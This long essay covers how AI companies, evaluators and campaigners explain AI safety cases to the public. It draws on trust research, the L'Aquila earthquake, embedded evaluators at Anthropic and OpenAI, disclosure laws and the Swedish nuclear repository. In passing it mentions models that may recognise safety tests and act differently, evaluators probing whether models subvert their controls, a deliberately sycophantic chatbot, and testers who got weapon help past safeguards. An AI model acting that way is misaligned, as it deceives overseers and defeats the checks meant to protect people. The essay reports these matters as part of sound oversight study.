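
O'Neill thinks many systems fail at the second job. Medical consent forms, for example, are often too complex for patients to understand. A signature protects the doctor from liability, but the patient might have trusted the doctor more after a short, honest account of the treatment. She also warns against "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters". An AI company that published a 186-page risk report for specialists and a cheerful blog post for everyone else would be doing much the same.

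### A test with a strong case and a weak one

O'Neill considers trustworthiness much harder to study than trust, because untrustworthy people have to hide that they are untrustworthy. An experimenter can get around this by creating a weak case on purpose. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) suggests measuring users' trust in a model, changing how good the model really is, and measuring their trust again. A larger change in trust indicates that more of the users' trust was warranted.

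The same idea works for explanations of safety cases. Suppose the pharmacy chain could have either a strong or a weak case for its assistant. In the strong case, pharmacists tested the assistant on 10,000 questions that customers had typed, spelling mistakes included, and an outside team got the same results. In the weak case, they tested it on 500 neatly written questions, and the chain has since switched models.

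Text A is the same for both cases: "Our experts have tested the assistant thoroughly, and your safety comes first." Text B states which questions the pharmacists used, who checked the results and what has changed since, so it differs between cases. Researchers show each participant one text about one case. Before and after reading it, the participant rates from 0 to 100 how much they trust the claim that the assistant is safe enough. The results below are invented, and everyone starts at 50.

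| | Trust after reading about the strong case | Trust after reading about the weak case | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 70 (up 20) | 70 (up 20) | Up 20 |
| Text B | 60 (up 10) | 35 (down 15) | Down 2.5 |

The measure of how well a text informs people is

change in trust for the strong case − change in trust for the weak case

For text A, this is 20 − 20 = 0. For text B, it is 10 − (−15) = 25.

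Only text B helps readers judge whether to use the assistant, because people who read text A trust it equally whether the evidence is good or bad. If people rely on the assistant without checking its answers whenever their trust is above 50, readers of text A will rely on both versions, while readers of text B will rely only on the well-tested one.

A company that measured only average trust would choose text A. It would be tempted to even with a strong safety case, since text A raises trust by 20 points and text B by only 10. But then the public couldn't tell the company apart from a competitor that had hardly tested its product, and the company would get no credit for its extra work.

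A large difference in trust between the strong and weak cases isn't enough by itself. A text that raised trust from 50 to 95 for the strong case and to 70 for the weak one would also score 25, but its readers would still trust the weak case too much. Researchers therefore need to look at the final level of trust as well as the change. They should also try several kinds of weakness, because a text may reveal that a test was small but not that the model has changed. Someone other than the company has to judge which case is strong.

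### What candour costs

Admitting a product's drawbacks can make people less willing to use it while making them trust the speaker more. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some participants read vague reassurance about a vaccine, and others read a clear account of its good or bad features. A clear account of bad features lowered willingness to get vaccinated but raised trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not raise willingness, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

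Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* also reports that clear accounts of neutral or positive facts increased support for the vaccines. Willingness therefore depended on how favorable the facts were, as it would with text B. Petersen calls the resulting hesitancy "reason-based", because authorities can still discuss the reasons with people. If the same holds for AI, the pharmacy's admission about misspelled drug names would make customers more wary of the assistant but more trusting of the chain. A survey therefore needs separate questions about the assistant and the chain.

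Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, compared persuasive official texts with balanced versions. The balanced texts gave benefits and risks, described the uncertainties and the quality of the evidence, and corrected likely misunderstandings. In the first experiment, British adults who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine rated the persuasive text 5.28 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the balanced one 5.39, a difference that could be due to chance. Their intention to get vaccinated didn't differ either. People who doubted the vaccines trusted the balanced text more, and only the most enthusiastic 14% or so found the persuasive text slightly more trustworthy.

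In the second experiment, about nuclear power, readers found the balanced text more trustworthy, but readers of the persuasive text expressed more support for nuclear power. A company that wants support more than trust therefore has a reason to write a persuasive text. Each balanced text differed from its persuasive version in several ways, so the experiments don't show which difference mattered.

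Candour about uncertainty may be most valuable when the evidence later turns out to be wrong. In Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), Charlotte Dries says people in her study kept more trust in a communicator who had explained the uncertainty at the start. This matters for AI because a company may have to raise a risk rating within months. The effect isn't the same for everyone, though. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) expected that people would dislike caveats more when the evidence supported what they already believed. That would fit the vaccine enthusiasts who preferred the persuasive text.

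### Reassurance at L'Aquila

The Italian city of L'Aquila had months of small tremors in the winter of 2008–09, and a local technician was alarming people with predictions of a large earthquake. On 31 March 2009, Italy's Civil Protection Department brought leading experts to the city. In a phone call that police recorded, the department's head, Guido Bertolaso, had described the meeting as a media operation to calm people down.

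Before the meeting began, his deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television reporter that there was no danger. He said the tremors were a good sign because they were releasing energy, and he agreed that residents could relax with a glass of wine. He was wrong about the energy. Each step up in magnitude means about 32 times more energy, so it would take roughly 2,800 tremors of magnitude 4 to release as much as one earthquake of magnitude 6.3. At the meeting, the experts thought a major earthquake unlikely but said nobody could rule it out.

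A magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck in the early hours of 6 April and killed 309 people. Many local families had a custom of going outdoors after a tremor, and relatives of the dead testified that some victims had stayed inside that night because of the official reassurance.

In 2012, a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecution's case was about the risk assessment and the reassurance, although many foreign newspapers reported that Italy had jailed scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. In 2014, an appeal court acquitted the six experts and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions in November 2015. A court acquitted Bertolaso in a separate trial in 2016.

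De Bernardinis gave his message, text A, in an interview before the experts met, so it could not have depended on their conclusions. Nobody knows how many people would have gone outside if he had said something else, but he could have told them, "A large earthquake in the next few days is unlikely, but we can't rule one out, and many old buildings here would not survive it. If you normally go outside after a tremor, we have no reason to tell you to stop."

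### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

Paul Slovic argued in 1993 that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He had asked students how 45 invented news items about a nuclear plant would affect their trust in its managers. Bad news affected trust much more than good news did. The good news that raised trust most was that a board of local people had gained the legal power to shut the plant down.

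Critics have questioned how general this is. In a British survey on genetically modified food, published in 2004, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon also found that bad news had more effect overall. But people with firm opinions interpreted both good and bad news in line with what they already thought, while the imbalance remained among people with no strong view.

An experiment with an AI financial adviser shows a similar imbalance. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine investing an inheritance. Half later learned that the investment had gained 10% a year, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Average trust across both groups fell from 3.13 to 2.99 out of 5. If success had raised trust as much as failure lowered it, the average would have stayed the same.

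Losing trust quickly can be reasonable, by the same odds calculation as for the Claude models' break-ins. If a safe AI system has a serious incident in 1% of months and an unsafe one in 20%, one incident multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by 20. A month without an incident divides those odds by only 1.24 (0.99 ÷ 0.80), so it takes about 14 such months to cancel out one incident. A company can regain trust faster by showing that it has fixed the cause, because the old record is then weaker evidence about the changed system.

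### What labels and audits tell people

A label could give the public the short, usable evidence that O'Neill asks for. But most experiments on AI labels vary only the label, so they can show whether people trust it but not whether that trust is justified.

Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants with a traffic-light label for trustworthiness. People trusted products with higher ratings more and would pay more for them. They rated products with no label about the same as those with a middling one, so the maker of a bad product would do better to leave the label off. Still, a label with several levels can lower trust as well as raise it, which a pass-or-fail certificate can't do reliably because people who see no certificate don't know whether the product failed or nobody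 tested it.

Evidence on whether certificates raise trust is mixed. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which AI labels raised trust and another that found no evidence of an increase. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, found that labels could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but that worries about a model's performance were harder to address. The doubts in a safety case are mostly about performance.

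In an experiment by Tausch and colleagues, some participants read nothing about checks on an AI adviser, some read that TÜV, a well-known German testing organisation, had certified it, and some read that a mathematical proof guaranteed it worked correctly. Average trust was 3.16, 3.06 and 3.04 out of 5 respectively, differences that could easily be due to chance. Although the proof was much stronger evidence than the certificate, people who read about it didn't trust the adviser more than those who read nothing. They only felt they understood it better. A communicator who has such strong evidence therefore needs to explain what it rules out, for example by saying, "This program cannot recommend a risky investment to a customer who has asked for a safe one."

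Two studies varied the quality of the AI. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave people tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, which they could do themselves or hand to one of ten AI systems. The researchers varied how many of the systems were bad. People with no information about quality used AI too little when most systems were good and too much when many were bad. When they could see each system's accuracy score, they avoided most of the bad ones. Seeing the scores helped people enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems.

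The score alone wasn't enough to judge a system, because a system could be accurate in tests and still have learned from poor data. In the market with the most bad systems, the researchers showed one group both the score and the quality of the data. These people avoided the bad systems but also underused the good ones. When a system would have been right nine times out of ten, they let it decide only about 58% of the time.

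*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found something similar with systems that state how confident they are. An overconfident system claims to be right more often than it is. In the first experiment, people trusted the accuracy of an overconfident system as much as that of a system whose stated confidence was correct (average ratings of 5.22 and 5.17). In the second experiment, people got help in judging the stated confidence, and the ratings were 4.42 for the overconfident system and 5.01 for the other. The help passes the two-case test because it lowered trust in the overconfident system by about 0.8 points and in the other by only about 0.16.

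People's stated trust in an AI may not match how much it influences them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that was set up to take their side. People who saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong trusted it slightly less than people who saw no warning. But afterwards they were about as convinced that they were in the right and no more willing to make amends, so a survey that measured only trust would have suggested that the warning worked.

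There is less evidence about audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside audits of AI companies, says that research in several industries consistently finds that audits make an organisation's claims more credible than self-reporting alone. A careless audit might also add credibility. To find out whether audits inform the public, researchers would have to compare how people react to audits of well-run and badly run companies. The answer will also depend on who does the audit and who pays for it.

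### Signs of manufactured trust

Few companies will run the two-case test on their own statements, but a reader can ask whether the company would have written each sentence if the evidence had been worse. The examples in this table are invented.

| Sign | Example | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Process in place of results | "The assistant went through a rigorous five-stage review." | What did the review find, and what would have made it fail? |
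| Selected benchmarks | "It came top on three safety tests." | Which other tests did the company run? |
| Borrowed authority | "We developed it with leading pharmacists." | What did they check, and do they agree that it is safe enough? |
| Candour as advertisement | "We are always open about the limits of AI." | Which limits, and how often do they cause harm? |

Company safety frameworks make it easy to substitute process for results. In *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, Samadi (2026) follows safety claims through thresholds, reviews and approvals to a short public document. He notes that readers may learn the outcome without the evidence behind it. He still thinks the frameworks are useful because an outsider can ask for a particular report by name.

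AI providers can report results selectively without lying. Erlei and colleagues note that providers generally have an incentive to reveal what looks good and hide what doesn't. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) cites a list of 43 "questionable research practices" that misrepresent what AI systems can do but fall short of outright misconduct.

An expert's endorsement or a seal wins trust partly because people misread what it stands for. Tausch and colleagues describe an early internet seal called WebTrust, which covered a shop's business and security practices. Shoppers took it as a sign that the products were good. Someone who reads that METR "reviewed" a risk report could make the same mistake.

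Candour is the hardest sign to judge, because honest companies are candid too. In Todkar's small study, *The Transparency Trap* (2026), some of the 52 participants took a disclaimer on AI-generated information as evidence of honesty, and one said it made the AI seem aware of its limitations. This evidence is weak because it comes from a few written comments. A line such as "AI can make mistakes" appears under both good and bad answers, so it shouldn't change anyone's trust in a particular answer. A statement such as "We didn't test misspelled drug names" is informative, because a company that had tested them couldn't truthfully say it.

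### Manufactured alarm

Alarm, like reassurance, should depend on the evidence. A text about a serious, common harm should worry people more than a text about a minor or very rare one. If both texts worry people equally, the worry comes from the presentation.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people to find out which would mobilise the public. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential, while messages about human extinction did worst in every demographic group. The researchers, from two advocacy organisations and a campaign agency, recommend vivid stories of present-day harm, "regardless of how common they may be". Their main example is the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. They acknowledge that such stories lead people to think these deaths are more common than they may be.

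This advice fails the two-case test, because the story would cause the same alarm whether such deaths happened to 1 user in 10,000 or 1 in 100 million. But the story is true, and even a rare harm can justify a law. The campaigners also want to get AI onto the political agenda, which is a different goal from teaching people its exact risks. They could do both by telling the story and adding how many similar cases are confirmed, among how many users, and how many may have gone unnoticed.

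Another problem with the strategy is that a voter could support a rule for reasons that have little to do with its purpose. The paper's stated concerns include catastrophe and extinction, but the strategy relies on worry about jobs and children to create demand for rules that reduce AI risks in general. Campaigners can avoid this problem by saying which risk each proposed rule would reduce.

Public statements can also create doubt that the evidence doesn't support. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its web page on vaccines and autism from saying that there is no link to saying that a link could not be ruled out, although the evidence had not changed. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans read the old text, the new text or neither. Those who read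 the new text thought vaccines riskier, were less willing to get vaccinated and trusted the agency less. People who explain a safety case therefore need to express doubt in proportion to the evidence for it. A critic who lists every conceivable flaw without saying which ones matter can mislead the public as badly as a company that lists none.

### When persuasion may be justified

Trippenbach and colleagues would reply that neutral information isn't enough when the public isn't paying attention to an issue. Elites and institutions then settle it, they argue, and the technology industry has a powerful lobby. They cite campaigns that put civil rights, the climate and guns on the political agenda. If a catastrophe is possible, a balanced leaflet that nobody reads could do more harm than a one-sided film that millions watch. Public health officials can make a similar argument during an epidemic.

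This is partly right, because some warnings, such as a fire alarm, shouldn't present both sides. But people obey a fire alarm because it usually stays silent when there is no fire, so even this blunt form of persuasion depends on the evidence. Someone who urges people to act can pass the two-case test too, provided they would have urged something else had the evidence been different.

High stakes alone can't justify one-sided persuasion, because almost everyone in the AI debate can claim them. A company may believe that delay will cost lives that AI-designed medicines could have saved, and a campaigner may believe that haste will kill everyone. If high stakes justified leaving out inconvenient evidence, both could do it, and the public couldn't tell who was right. The officials at L'Aquila also thought the stakes were high, because they feared a panic.

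Urgency is a better excuse than high stakes for asking people to act before they have weighed the evidence. People have no time to weigh it during an evacuation, but voters considering an AI law usually have weeks or months. In that time, a campaigner or company can give the evidence and the recommendation separately: "We think the law should require outside testing before release. Here is the evidence for that, here is the best evidence against it, and here is what would change our minds."

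## Deciding who speaks and who can check

Readers judge a public statement partly by who signs it. A developer knows the most about its model, but it earns money when people think the model is safe. An outsider usually has less to gain, but can often see only what the developer shows them. Whoever plans a statement therefore has to choose a speaker and arrange for someone else to check the claim.

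### Six possible speakers

| Speaker | What it knows | What it may publish | Who pays | Evidence on its credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything its staff have found | Anything that laws and contracts allow | Customers and investors | Only 37% of Americans want companies to test their own AI |
| Outside evaluator | What the developer lets it see | What its agreement allows | Donors, governments or the developer | 72% want independent experts to test AI, but few name them unprompted |
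| Government institute | Its own test results, often from models that developers lend it | What the government and its agreements allow | Taxpayers | 48% want government testing; trust depends partly on party |
| Regulator | What the law lets it demand | Often only summaries | Taxpayers or industry fees | As for government institutes |
| Journalist | Documents, interviews and leaks | Almost anything accurate | Readers, advertisers or donors | Can expose a gap between promise and practice, but sometimes misreports a rating |
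| Citizens' panel | What organisers and witnesses tell it | Its own report | Whoever commissions it | Voters who read a panel's summary learned from it |

The percentages come from the Gallup poll described earlier, which asked who should test AI, not whom people would believe.

Payment can affect what an evaluator reports. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned some auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central pool and had a second team check their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the change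 in payment.

Citizens' panels have less expertise, but they can show what ordinary people conclude after hearing the evidence. In Oregon, panels of about two dozen voters have written one-page guides to ballot measures, and researchers found that people who read the guides knew more about the measures. In 2016, South Australia asked a jury of about 50 citizens to write a short guide to an official report that favoured importing nuclear waste. Two-thirds of a second jury of about 350 then rejected the plan under any circumstances. A panel's approval is informative because the government or company that commissions it can't count on getting it.

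The developer should usually state the claim in an AI safety case, because it has the evidence and is responsible for the product. An outside evaluator should publish its verdict under its own name. If the developer summarises that verdict instead, it can choose which part to quote, as the two truthful but incomplete summaries of METR's May review showed.

### What evaluators could see and say in late 2026

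Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). They could miss any harm the model had done inside the company months earlier and couldn't see whether the company's monitoring covered every use. They might also lack control over their own reports. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account, as METR disclosed at the top of the account.

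Anthropic then announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team deeper, employee-like access. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. Boero explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

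The right to remove evidence can matter a great deal even without a veto. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and say which findings depended on the missing material. According to Brinsa, Anthropic could also decline individual requests for information, and METR neither asked for nor got a chance to try the unreleased models.

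METR's independence is also in dispute. It is funded mainly by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. But the companies give it substantial free use of their models, which it needs for its work. Gyges (2026) answers "No" in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, citing METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He also objects that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. These are good reasons not to call METR a regulator, but they don't show that its findings are wrong, and METR has published criticism of Anthropic's reports more than once.

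OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ:

- **Apollo Research** has six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them.
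- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It will set its own priorities within the agreed access.
- **Transluce** has six weeks to examine OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that it takes no payment but that OpenAI covers the computing costs. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
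- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work.

Apollo has negotiated unusually specific terms on publication, which Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

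OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complains that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two assessors seem free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Until it does, a spokesperson shouldn't say that "independent experts have full access to our systems".

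### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

An evaluation makes a product safer only if someone acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. The researchers identified 179 findings of significant risk in particular models or developers. For 154 of them (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response, such as a new safeguard that the company credited to the finding.

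Companies may have fixed some of these problems without saying so. But even if they had fixed half of the 154, the other 77 would remain, and the public couldn't tell which. The study also found that governments had taken up 40 of 211 adverse findings in policy, with binding action in only one case. It covered a period that ended before the new access arrangements began, so it can't show whether those help.

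Companies sometimes respond to an outside evaluation by changing a document more than the product. METR, for example, published an updated version of its May review because it expected Anthropic to revise the report METR had criticised. A public statement that mentions an outside evaluation should therefore say what the evaluator found, what the company changed and whether anyone has tested the change, not just that the company welcomed the feedback.

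### What the law requires companies to publish

Three sets of rules now cover much of this reporting. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to large developers of frontier models. Developers can also voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since 2025, for companies that sign |
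| What the public gets | A safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises its catastrophic-risk assessment and the role of outside evaluators | Broadly the same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks |
| What officials get | Summaries of risks from internal use, and reports of serious incidents | Incident reports within 72 hours | The fuller framework and model reports, and incident reports |
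| What the company may leave out of the public version | Trade secrets and details that could harm security or public safety | Broadly the same | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |

SB 53 requires a company to describe and justify what it removes from a published document, as far as it safely can, and to keep the original for five years. It also bars the company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. None of these rules requires a version that lay readers can understand. A company can comply by posting a technical document on its website, and someone else may have to explain it to the public.

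According to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the idea behind SB 53 is that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. California still needs more capacity to check them. Companies elsewhere disclose much less. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) cites a count of 857 model releases by nine Chinese companies since 2021. Only 31 had a published safety result for the specific model, and only nine had one by launch, though the companies may have run tests privately.

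### When secrecy is justified, and what to say about it

Some details would help attackers. If testers find a prompt that makes a model explain how to produce a nerve agent, publishing the prompt would give it to everyone. Security researchers often report a flaw to the product's maker first and publish it after a fix or a deadline. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants assessors to allow time for repairs. A public summary can usually still describe the kind of harm, how often the attack worked and whether the company has fixed the problem.

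Commercial secrecy is harder to judge. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's November assessment harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. If faster AI development is dangerous, there is also a safety argument for withholding them. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so readers can't tell how much each reason mattered.

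An outside reviewer who has seen the redacted material can help. Under its safety policy, Anthropic asks reviewers whether they agree with the stated reasons for redactions and whether the redacted material matters to any disagreement. In its review of the pilot sabotage report, METR (2025) judged the redactions justified on balance. However, the policy requires outside review in only two cases. One is when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", and Anthropic's own leadership or oversight trust decides whether a report meets these conditions. The other is when the trust asks for a review, which can be private.

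Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they could question its scientific judgment. They could also tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one, which they can't do if each publishes only a verdict.

When some evidence has to stay secret, a public summary should say:

- who could remove material, and for what reasons
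- what kind of material they removed, and roughly how much
- whether the conclusions depend on it
- whether an outside reviewer thought the removals reasonable
- what access the evaluator asked for and didn't get
- who paid for the evaluation

This can be brief. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the third point in one sentence, stating that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. For the November assessment, a fair summary would be: "METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders can't fully check this estimate."

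The evaluator also needs the right to say publicly that a redaction affected its conclusions. If METR reports no such effect, readers can be mildly reassured, but only if its contract allows it to mention redactions.

### How Sweden explained a nuclear waste repository

The closest precedent for explaining an AI safety case to the public is explaining the case for burying radioactive waste. The builder of a repository must argue that the waste will stay isolated for up to a million years. Nobody can test this directly, so the argument depends heavily on models and assumptions, as a case about an AI catastrophe does.

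The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has collected experience from such projects since 2000 through its Forum on Stakeholder Confidence. The forum favours small steps that a country can reverse, with public involvement at each one. A 2017 report by the agency, *Communication on the Safety Case for a Deep Geological Repository*, discusses how to make communication part of a safety case from the start, rather than adding it after the technical work. Its lessons come from practitioners' successes and failures, not from controlled experiments.

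Sweden's waste company, SKB, first looked for volunteers in the north. In local referendums, 71% of voters in Storuman rejected further work in 1995, and 54% did so in Malå in 1997. SKB accepted both results and left. It later concentrated on Oskarshamn and Östhammar, which already had nuclear power stations.

These municipalities had a veto, which the government could override only in narrow circumstances. A national fund, financed by a fee on nuclear power, paid for them to hire staff and study SKB's plans. Oskarshamn treated the government's regulators as its own experts and made it a rule to keep questioning SKB until it got clear answers. Environmental groups also received public money, so they could criticize SKB without relying on it for funding.

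SKB chose Östhammar as the repository site in 2009. The municipality asked who would be responsible for the waste after the repository closed, and in 2020 parliament amended the law to make the state ultimately responsible. Some researchers also argued that the copper canisters for the waste could corrode faster than SKB assumed, which was a defeater for a central step of the safety case. In January 2018, an environmental court told the government that SKB needed to provide more evidence on the canisters, while the nuclear regulator recommended approval. Östhammar cancelled a referendum planned for that March. SKB submitted more evidence, the regulator again supported the plan, and the council voted 38 to 7 in favour in October 2020. The government approved the repository in 2022.

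In polls commissioned by SKB, about four in five Östhammar residents supported the repository, compared with 29% in Storuman. The difference probably had more to do with finding a willing community than with good explanations changing people's minds. These were different people in different places, and many in Östhammar knew the nuclear industry as an employer. SKB and its owners had also promised the two finalists up to 2 billion kronor in investment, though three-quarters of it was for the municipality that didn't get the repository. The process did get residents' questions answered, in one case through a change in the law.

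### Why AI companies can't simply copy this

AI has no host community like Östhammar, whose people lived near the site, had an elected council and could negotiate for themselves. The people at risk from an AI catastrophe live everywhere, and no council represents them all. A citizens' panel chosen by lot could ask questions on their behalf, but people who weren't on it might not accept its answers.

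The public also has no veto. SKB had to answer Östhammar because the council could say no. Bystanders can't refuse the risk from a frontier model the way a customer can refuse to use the pharmacy's assistant. In Slovic's study, what most increased students' trust in a nuclear plant was hearing that local people could shut it down, so an AI company that only invites questions shouldn't expect the same effect.

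The public also has less time to learn enough to check an AI safety case. SKB applied for permission in 2011 and waited almost 11 years for the government's decision. Its design changed little in that time, so residents could learn about the copper canisters. Anthropic, by contrast, publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each may cover a new model. An AI model, unlike spent fuel, may also recognise a safety test and behave differently during it.

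Public funding for independent critics would be easier to copy. A permanent citizens' panel could have its own budget for experts and keep a public list of unanswered questions from one model to the next. Its members wouldn't have to start again with every release, and the public could see which questions a company had avoided. But unless a law let the panel delay a release, the company could still go ahead without answering them.

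## Writing the public statement and testing it

Suppose an AI developer has finished its safety case and wants to publish one sentence: "Extensive testing found that the model poses very low risk of helping anyone build a weapon." The developer, here called Tarn, its model Tarn 4 and the evidence file below are all invented. The file contains these facts:

- The claim covers chemical and biological weapons, people without scientific training, and Tarn 4 in the company's chat app as of March.
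- Tarn's staff asked the model 2,000 dangerous questions in English, and it refused them all.
- With the safeguards on, 40 outside testers spent 20 hours each trying to get dangerous help. Three succeeded. Tarn has repaired the weaknesses they used but hasn't tested the repairs.
- With the safeguards off, 30 people planned a weapon on paper with the model's help, and 30 others used only a web search. Specialists thought none of the 60 plans would work. They gave the two groups average scores of 31 and 27 out of 100, and the true difference could be anywhere from −4 to 12 points.
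- In 9 of the 40 testers' sessions, the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test.
- Five of Tarn's seven assessors rated the risk "very low", and two rated it "low". Nobody calculated a number.
- A laboratory that Tarn paid watched the 40 testers and checked the count.

The sentence gives a false impression, since three people did get dangerous help. "Testing found" is misleading too, because "very low" was the assessors' judgement and not a test result. "Extensive" mostly refers to the 2,000 questions, which are weak evidence about an attacker who keeps rewording a request until it works.

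### The drug facts box

The best-tested model for a one-page replacement comes from medicine. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) describes a one-page summary built around a table of the chance of each outcome with and without a drug. Its example is Abilify, which doctors can add to an antidepressant that isn't working well enough. The box shows that with Abilify, an extra 11 patients in 100 improved substantially and an extra 21 in 100 had severe restlessness. The manufacturer's advertisement gave no figures for the benefit and listed the restlessness among milder effects such as headaches and nausea.

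In two randomised trials published in 2009, people saw the same drug advertisements with either a facts box or the usual small print. The Doctor Will See You Now reports that 231 adults took part in the heartburn drug trial and 219 in the heart drug trial. In the heartburn drug trial, 68% of people who saw the box chose the better drug, compared with 31% of those who didn't. In the heart drug trial, according to Dartmouth Medicine, 72% of people who saw the box correctly identified how much a drug reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of those who didn't. Without the box, 65% overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten or more.

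A later national trial with 2,944 people is closer to the problem of AI tests. Regulators often approve a drug because it improves a surrogate outcome, such as cholesterol, which stands in for the outcome patients care about, such as heart attacks. Among participants who read a short explanation of this, 71% chose a drug that had reduced heart attacks over one that had only lowered cholesterol, compared with 59% of those who didn't read it. A similar note about how little anyone knows about new drugs raised the share who chose an equally effective older drug from 34% to 53%. Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* reports that notes that only explained the problem worked as well as notes that also told people what to do. An AI model's refusals in a test are a surrogate outcome too, so Tarn's page should explain what those refusals can't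 show.

In the 2009 trials, the small print lacked much of the information in the box, so the results don't show that the layout itself helps. Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, gave 2,305 British adults the same facts about a treatment, either as a table or as paragraphs. Readers of the table answered 79.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 69.7% for readers of the paragraphs. The two groups trusted the information about equally and made similar treatment choices. Six weeks later, both groups could answer only about 30% of the questions from memory, so a public page has to be easy to find again.

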